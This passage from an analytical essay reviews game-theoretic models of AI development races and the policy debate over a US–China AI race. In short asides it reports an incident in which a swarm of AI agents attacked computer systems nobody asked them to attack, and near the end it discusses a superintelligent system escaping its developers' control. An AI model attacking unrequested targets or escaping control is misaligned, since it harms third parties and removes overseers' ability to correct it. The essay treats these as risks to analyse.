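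- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

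For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with *μ* at 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its corner-cutting is less likely to ruin its own success, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same.

The teams gain nothing from the safety they give up. If two teams both cut safety to 0.75, each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both were completely safe, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

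### What the rivals know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team of capability *x* chooses a safety of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the most risk, because they rarely win and so have little to lose by making a victory riskier. With two bitter rivals, each team's safety is half its capability. When *μ* is 1.5, the winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety of only 0.75, which every team would have chosen if none had known even its own capability.

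If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses *Δ*/*e* because it is the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to undercut it.

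If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.6. The second team could win only by setting its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth slightly less to it than the 0.3 it gets if the leader wins. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.3. If the gap were zero, the leader would take no precautions, however mild the rivalry.

For two bitter rivals, averaging over all the possible gaps gives a 52 per cent chance of disaster. The formulas give these results for *μ* = 1.5:

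| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues highlighted their finding that information makes the race more dangerous. Most of the increase in the table comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. Learning about rivals adds little, and at the lower enmity it even reduces the risk. It matters more when skill counts for more. With two bitter rivals and *μ* at 3, the risk is 0 per cent when teams have no information, 15 per cent when each knows only its own capability, and 30 per cent when each knows everyone's. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner appears only if every team happens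 to be weak, but when they are public, the top two need only be close, which happens much more often.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

*Racing to the Precipice* recommends merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams might sometimes keep their capabilities secret, though they add that secrecy can hinder trust.

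### When luck helps decide the winner

The advice about secrecy depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Under that assumption, two teams that know they are level have a very strong incentive to cut safety a little further.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They keep the rest of the model, with two states as the racers, but a state whose score is ahead by *d* now wins with probability

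1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.25, that chance is 56 per cent when *m* is 1, 82 per cent when *m* is 6, and 99 per cent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one.

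A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners. When *m* is close to 0, neither state takes any risk. States are still at least as safe when they don't know their own capability as when they do.

But the warning about openness no longer holds in general. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. When capabilities are public, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Luck makes cutting safety much less tempting in a close race, because a small cut no longer settles the result. As luck matters more, states that don't know each other's capabilities reduce their cuts more slowly, because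 a weak state still has reason to gamble.

A blanket rule in favour of secrecy would be a mistake, but AI may be one of the cases where openness does harm. The race is fairly decisive if developers can reliably get a better system by using more computing power, and much less so if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so a government deciding whether to publish its progress would have to guess whether the race was decisive enough for openness to do harm.

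They also drop the assumption that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company that comes second may still have a powerful and poorly tested system. When both states' precautions count equally, each has less reason to take them, because some of its care makes a rival's victory safer. At an enmity of 0.9, safety falls to 55 per cent of its previous level when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In a fully decisive race with *μ* at 1.44, that raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 56 per cent.

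The historical cases in the article are less convincing than the mathematics. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, compared with its own 40, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These episodes show that governments hurry when they think they are behind, but they don't show anyone making a technology less safe to finish it sooner, which is what the model is about.

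The atomic bomb is a closer match. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and they spent heavily on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the first bomb test as a sign that safety then gave way to speed, because it went ahead despite Teller's fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But physicists had already calculated that risk before the test, so it is weak evidence for their claim.

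### Two countries and a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simpler model in a RAND Corporation paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

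If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, when AGI arrives. We can read *c* as an average. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 200 gives a *c* of 20.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it, and it costs *c*. Acceleration is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does when

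(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The game is symmetrical, so the table gives one country's expected payoff only:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back (*c* = 10)** | 60 | 34 |
| **Accelerate (*c* = 10)** | 66 | 50 |
| **Hold back (*c* = 20)** | 60 | 24 |
| **Accelerate (*c* = 20)** | 56 | 40 |

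When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, a country that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. The game is then a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Restraint is stable at *c* = 20, but not very robust. With these payoffs, a country should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will, whereas the threshold in Schelling's game of surprise attack was one half. Each country would need to be quite sure of the other's restraint, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on ways to check what a rival is doing.

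In RAND's model, if one country accelerates, the other's payoff is 16 higher if it accelerates too, however large *c* is. Both countries suffer the full damage *c* as soon as either one accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first with a safe system, so holding back can't reduce it.

This assumption matters a good deal, though Abraham and colleagues do not make the calculation that shows it. Suppose that the cost *c* falls on both countries only if a country that accelerated wins the race, with everything else unchanged. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival wins 70 per cent of the time, so it expects 76 − 0.7*c*, against 60 for holding back. Accelerating is better only if *c* is below about 23. If the rival accelerates, matching it gives 60 − *c* and holding back gives 44 − 0.7*c*, so matching is better only if *c* is below about 53.

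Above 53, each country should hold back whatever its rival does, so the race stops even if the countries don't trust each other. Abraham and colleagues find that the race can stop this way in their own version only if being careful makes a country more likely to finish first. In that version, a careful country can prevent a disaster by winning, and if the disaster is bad enough, a 30 per cent chance of preventing it is worth more than a better chance at the prize.

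The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. Abraham and colleagues intend *c* to cover misuse by people who want new weapons and instability that could lead to war between great powers, as well as a misaligned system. A hurried programme might cause some of this harm even if it lost. RAND's version therefore does not show that the size of a disaster can never deter a country from matching a reckless rival.

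Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in that round. If neither country can react to what the other does and *c* is 10, restraint survives only if ordinary AI products earn more at the slower pace. The slower pace must earn about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. The slower pace seems unlikely to earn more, because faster development should usually bring better products sooner.

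Restraint is much easier to sustain if each country can see the other accelerate and respond by accelerating permanently. Without the ordinary products, and with *c* still at 10, the formula for this version implies that restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in any one round. A country that breaks the agreement probably won't win before its rival responds, and after that the race is level again but dangerous. This result requires that countries can reliably detect acceleration and have enough time left to respond.

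### Launching a system that is expected to do more harm than good

A country gets no chance to respond if its rival can win with a single decision to launch. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the theory of investment under uncertainty to that situation. The theory normally favours delay when an investment is irreversible and its value is very uncertain, because waiting may prevent an expensive mistake. Tan asks why states and companies would hurry to deploy AGI when the possible mistake is so much worse than a lost investment.

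Let *V* be the value of an aligned AGI, *I* the cost of launching it, *π* the chance that it is aligned, and *D* the loss that each side suffers if it is not. The loser of the race receives a share, *S*, of the prize. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Because the disaster term cancels, leading is better than following once the prize is larger than

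*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

But the launch is worth making in its own right only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where developers launch a system even though they expect the launch to do them more harm than good.

For example, suppose that launching costs 10, a disaster costs each side 500, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and the loser gets none of the prize. Launching is better than letting the rival launch if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the launcher expects to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. If the prize is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 30 by launching, but it launches because it expects to lose 100 if its rival launches instead.

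If the prize stays at 100 and safety improves with time, leading becomes better than following once the system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A developer with no rival would not break even until the chance was 85 per cent. Tan assumes that this chance, *π*, rises with the time spent on safety research, *τ*, according to *π* = 1 − exp(−*λτ*). If *λ* is 0.2 per year, the race ends after about six months, whereas a developer with no rival would need nine and a half years to break even.

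Developers reach such an early launch date in small steps. If one plans to launch after nine and a half years, its rival would rather launch a day earlier, since the system would be almost as safe and whoever launches first gets the whole prize. The other developer then prefers to launch a day before that. The date keeps getting earlier until leading is no better than following. In RAND's repeated game, a country could respond to acceleration before it was too late, but here the launch ends the race, so the rival has no later chance to punish it.

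This makes warning time very important. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has no reason to rush. Near the end, the same monitoring could make the trailing side panic and launch first. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar about public knowledge in a close, decisive race.

Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race on its own, because it would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which does not affect the lower threshold. This goes a little too far. A warning shot might also convince developers that their systems are less likely to be aligned, which would raise the threshold. But cutting *π* from 80 to 40 per cent only raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25, so developers competing for a prize of 100 would still launch.

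A worse disaster speeds up the race if a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, because the developer then has more to gain from launching first. In the example, a developer that puts its own chance of alignment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent gains an additional 50 from going first. Doubling the size of the disaster would double that gain.

Tan proposes changing the incentives by sharing the prize and by penalizing unsafe launches. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the lower threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 25, and if the two sides shared the prize equally, there would be no reason to lead. A regulator could also make the developer that launches an unsafe system pay a private penalty. This would not cancel out, because only the leader would face it. To make developers as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses,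 the penalty would have to be 2*D*, or 1,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the penalty is more useful for disasters that people could survive and pay for.

### Why a laggard may gamble more than a leader

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals that know each other's capabilities are most dangerous when they are equally capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper marked preliminary, finds that an unequal race can be more dangerous.

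The model has two players, each with a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 that both can see. In each period, a player may deploy the technology or wait. At the end of the period, each player has some chance of moving up a level. A player can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a player has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both players.

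Suppose one player is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The laggard can deploy only a basic version, and the risk is high because it barely understands what it is deploying. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with much less risk. A laggard desperate enough to gamble therefore becomes safer when it catches up.

Whether a laggard gambles on safety depends on its enmity towards the leader and on how well its inferior technology works. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard waits until it has caught up before cutting corners. A very hostile one that is close enough to have a real chance of winning cuts corners straight away. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but near enough to win by taking a short cut. The leader may then take more risk as well,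 to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

The two models give different results for close races because they make different assumptions about catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap means that a smaller cut in safety is enough to win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a player catches up by learning how the technology works, and can use that knowledge to be safer. An AI developer that copied its rival's system without understanding it would fit the first model better, while one that caught up by building its own expertise would fit the second.

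Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the players start one level apart. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both players deploy it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can be content to wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader can be content to wait too, and if the two draw level they deploy only the safer version. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both players would then use a technology they had been avoiding.

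Safety research does reduce the risk once players are already deploying their most powerful systems. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. The figures are a best case, because Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several, and real rivals might settle into a worse one.

### What the models leave open

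The 25 and 52 per cent chances of disaster follow from chosen values of *μ*, *m* and *e*, which nobody has measured for AI, so they are not forecasts. They can show that a sensible developer might take a terrible risk, and which changes would lead it to take less risk, but they are not evidence that any developer has taken such a risk.

All the models assume that safety slows a developer down. In *Racing to the Precipice* this is true by definition, because the score is capability minus safety. The assumption is plausible for much safety work, but an unreliable system may also be hard to use or sell. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that rapid development might cause small accidents, and that the country that rushed could then lose its lead to a public backlash. If cutting safety caused such delays often enough, developers would have little reason to do it.

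Most of these models also assume that developers share one correct estimate of the odds, though Tan allows them to disagree about whose system is safer. A real team has to estimate its own *s* and may be under pressure to believe that *s* is high. If each team overestimates its safety, the true risk will be greater than calculated.

The incentive to race also depends on the size of the prize. In RAND's example, lowering *A* from 100 to 40 reduces the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 4, so a cost of 10 is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Tan's early launches likewise depend on the loser getting almost nothing. Companies may value second place differently from states, and some critics argue that with the correct payoffs, racing is against a state's own interest.

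The risk also depends heavily on enmity. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk when teams know nothing about their capabilities. With *μ* at 1.5 and an enmity of 0.2, two such teams would take no risk. But the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues still give a 21 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 13 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

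## The case for staying ahead of a less careful rival

Most models of AI races treat the racers as equally careful. People who want the United States to stay ahead think this leaves out the main point. They expect their rival to take more risks with the technology, or to do worse things with it if it works, so a careful developer that drops out makes everyone less safe. Their argument has four steps:

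1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely shape what happens next.
3. The likeliest rival is less careful, or has worse aims.
4. A developer that is far enough ahead can spend part of its lead on safety.

A careful developer should therefore race now so that it can slow down later. Someone can accept this argument while taking the danger of AI very seriously, which helps explain why it appeals to people who run AI companies.

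### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this case early and in unusual detail in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps within months. The leading country would then have billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

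Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what such a lead could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence that such a lead would be decisive against a country that does.

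Aschenbrenner argued that China could still win the race, though many people in 2024 thought American restrictions on chip exports had ruled that out. China could build power stations faster than the United States and could steal what it had not invented. He feared that a Chinese victory might be permanent, because a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would have little to fear from the coups and rebellions that have threatened past dictators.

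He also takes alignment seriously. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the most rapid progress, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it for this purpose, whereas one with a two-month lead would have no margin. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since in it a leader whose rivals can see its capability chooses more safety when its lead is larger.

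Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built some more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state that secretly broke a treaty could win before anyone responded. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

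### How officials and companies argue for a lead

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that a country that leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour. The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI companies and a "DX rating", which would give AI projects priority for supplies. Neither measure addresses safety. The recommendation relies on the claim that the first builder will shape the future, and it includes no promise to slow down later.

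In a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That sounds like a decisive strategic advantage, but the administration gives more ordinary reasons for seeking it. Its *AI Action Plan* page says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Asia Times quotes a comparison with the space race, which the Soviet Union lost without losing its ability to defend itself. *America's AI Action Plan* also includes research into interpretability and control among its policies, so the administration wants safer systems, though it presents this work as part of winning the AI race.

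By 2026 officials were describing much higher stakes. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Bessent later softened his position a little. He still criticized "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

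David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, puts the American lead at only six to nine months. In June he warned that too much regulation could lose it (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). But in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He wrote in a message that the easiest way for the two companies to prevent superintelligence was to agree with each other not to create it (quoted in Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process. If the lead is as fragile as Sacks thinks, a voluntary slowdown could lose it too. He might answer that companies can end a voluntary slowdown much faster than Congress can repeal a law.

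At Anthropic, the argument is about who should lead AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He proposes building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. He now wants the whole industry to slow down, but Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Those projects, he writes, "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

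### Kreps on the danger of a slow race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure what their rivals can do. Her argument rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own, or even strike early. AI makes this harder to avoid because satellites cannot detect algorithms.

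A faster race would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. Governments could use it to forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to start a war by accident.

Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power they use. Without that transparency, speed would do little for stability, yet a race gives states good reasons to hide this information. She concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may lose out, and suggests building up transparency in small steps.

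Her historical example also doesn't fully fit her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they all happened after the first atomic bomb. The bomb didn't end the uncertainty, and the United States was still badly overestimating Soviet missile numbers more than a decade later.

Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would have left a long period of ambiguity for racing to shorten. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, racing would shorten that period only a little and would leave less time for safety work, a drawback Kreps hardly discusses. The technical failures she considers are mostly "hallucinations", in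 which a system produces false statements, rather than systems with unintended goals.

### Is the rival really more reckless?

The best evidence concerns misuse. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek carry the same risks as American ones but lack the measures that reduce them. When Anthropic tested models with 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, a DeepSeek model refused to answer 4, while two of Anthropic's own models refused 13 and 12.

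That is a real difference, though Anthropic was testing a competitor. Anthropic also judged that DeepSeek's models were not capable enough to create materially new dangers, and a weak model needs fewer safeguards. The test doesn't show what a Chinese company would do with a powerful system it could not verify, which matters most in a race.

American companies have had serious failures of their own. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An advocate of racing could reply that these companies at least investigate and publish their failures. If Chinese developers report fewer failures, they may be more careful, have weaker systems, or not be disclosing them.

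The claim that a rival has worse aims doesn't depend on any of this. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he points to the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the censorship of private messages as reasons not to trust them with such power. Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that it justifies a rushed deployment, because a government's aims matter only if it can control its AI. Bauschard complains that Amodei imagines AI staying obedient to states whenever he writes about China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei also mentions China's alignment risks, but Bauschard is right to ask why the United States would still control a system powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

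### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

If Sacks's estimate is right, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up between two-thirds and all of the American lead, leaving the country in the close race that both want to avoid. A lead of this size might allow one serious delay, but hardly two.

A government also has to be willing to let its lead shrink. Sacks cited the lead as a reason to avoid regulation, which suggests that politicians may be more willing to protect a lead than to let it shrink. Amodei's position fits the argument better because he would use the time a lead provides.

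Even a large national lead may give individual companies no extra time. Brundage notes that outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to competition, though companies may also have become more efficient at testing. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow each company to relax its safeguards if others do. The competitive pressure came largely from other American companies, so a lead over China does not reduce it.

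Advocates can answer that a lead is worth having because a country without one cannot slow down safely, even if it wants to. This is a good argument for keeping an existing lead but a weaker one for cutting safety to gain a lead, because the country has to give up the safety first and may never restore it.

### Does racing speed the rival up?

In March 2023, a few months after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, China's State Council said that foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports this statement in the same chapter that recommends a race. It also shows that China's drive for self-reliance long predates these restrictions, with national technology programmes going back to the atomic bomb project that succeeded in 1964. American pressure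 probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

Chinese officials and commentators publicly reject the idea of a race for dominance. China's commerce ministry criticized Amodei's September essay, in which he proposed an AI slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Experts interviewed by the state-run *Global Times* thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't were both trying to contain China, and they called for coordination in place of zero-sum thinking (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Anthropic's Chhabra (2025), by contrast, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance". Public statements can't settle what China's leaders want, but officials in Washington would see much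 the same behavior whether China was hurrying to escape containment or to win.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of the world helps make itself true. If governments come to see AI mainly as a matter of national survival, they will treat each other's projects as threats. Aschenbrenner could reply that China would notice the importance of AI without his help, which is plausible because its technology programmes are long-standing.

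Theft can turn the leader's progress into a rival's more directly. Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal a finished system and then develop it with less caution than its inventors. Every advance by a badly guarded American company could then help the competitor it was meant to beat. He proposed securing the laboratories quickly, but Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were still far from ready to stop skilled government hackers. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics, and that he did not expect developments including looser export controls.

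Amodei replies that a country can stay ahead by slowing its rival instead of hurrying. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. Restricting chips is meant to prevent that. He has written that the United States and its allies might then take a "commanding and long-lasting lead", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. The restrictions give the leader more time if they work, but they also give China a reason to fear that it will soon be too late to catch up. Bauschard cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before then.

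### When each side thinks the other is reckless

The argument becomes most dangerous when both sides believe it. Suppose that developers A and B have no enmity at all. Each values a good outcome at 1, whoever brings it about, and a disaster at 0. Each thinks that its own rushed system would cause a disaster 20 per cent of the time and its rival's 50 per cent of the time. A verified system from either would fail 2 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example, a developer that races alone finishes first, and otherwise the chances are even. A then expects these payoffs, and B's reasoning is the mirror image:

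| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| **A races** | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A should wait if B waits but race if B races, because A thinks racing would then cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 35 per cent. If A is unsure what B will do, it should race whenever it thinks B is more than about 55 per cent likely to race. If A put the risk from B's rushed system at 70 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 42 per cent.

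In this trust dilemma, neither developer wants to dominate the other. Each races only because it thinks the other is less careful, and they can't both be right. If they agreed that all rushed systems were equally dangerous, they would gain nothing by racing, because the risk would be the same whoever won. The situation meets Bostrom's test for a Type-2a vulnerability, since both would wait if they coordinated.

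The belief that someone will build advanced AI anyway is a large part of the problem, because it makes each side nearly certain that the other will race. Reassurance could still work if each side could verify that the other was waiting, but it would be much less effective between governments that also believe "whoever wins AI wins".

Aschenbrenner also expects a strong incentive to disable the other side's AI data centres before the leader pulls irreversibly ahead. Doing so would be close to a first strike in the original sense.

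## The case that racing is against the racer's own interest

Advocates of staying ahead accept that an AI race is dangerous, but think a country that drops out will do worse. Their critics reply that racing also endangers the country that races, and that a government that understood this would rather not race. If the critics are right, a race would come mainly from mistrust and from false beliefs about the technology or the rival.

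### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, and ask what else follows from them. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They do not try to settle how dangerous superintelligence is.

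The advantage would be decisive only under narrow conditions. AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interfere with a gradual improvement before it became decisive. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy.

But if China believed that an American project would soon make China's deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project first. Chinese leaders might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and think none of them works. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret,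 but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but that would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

The risk of theft creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the system, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

This part of the argument may depend on more foresight than governments have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. Their complacency would make a preventive war less likely, but would also make them slower to guard against a system that escapes control.

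The racer could also lose control of its own AI, since a system able to defeat any army in the world could defeat its owner's. A sudden leap in capability makes this more likely, because control methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to find new ones.

Even if the United States kept control, a few people in a company or the security services would hold a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. A government that raced to protect democracy from China could therefore end American democracy. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it will not deter a leader who expects to be one of those few people.

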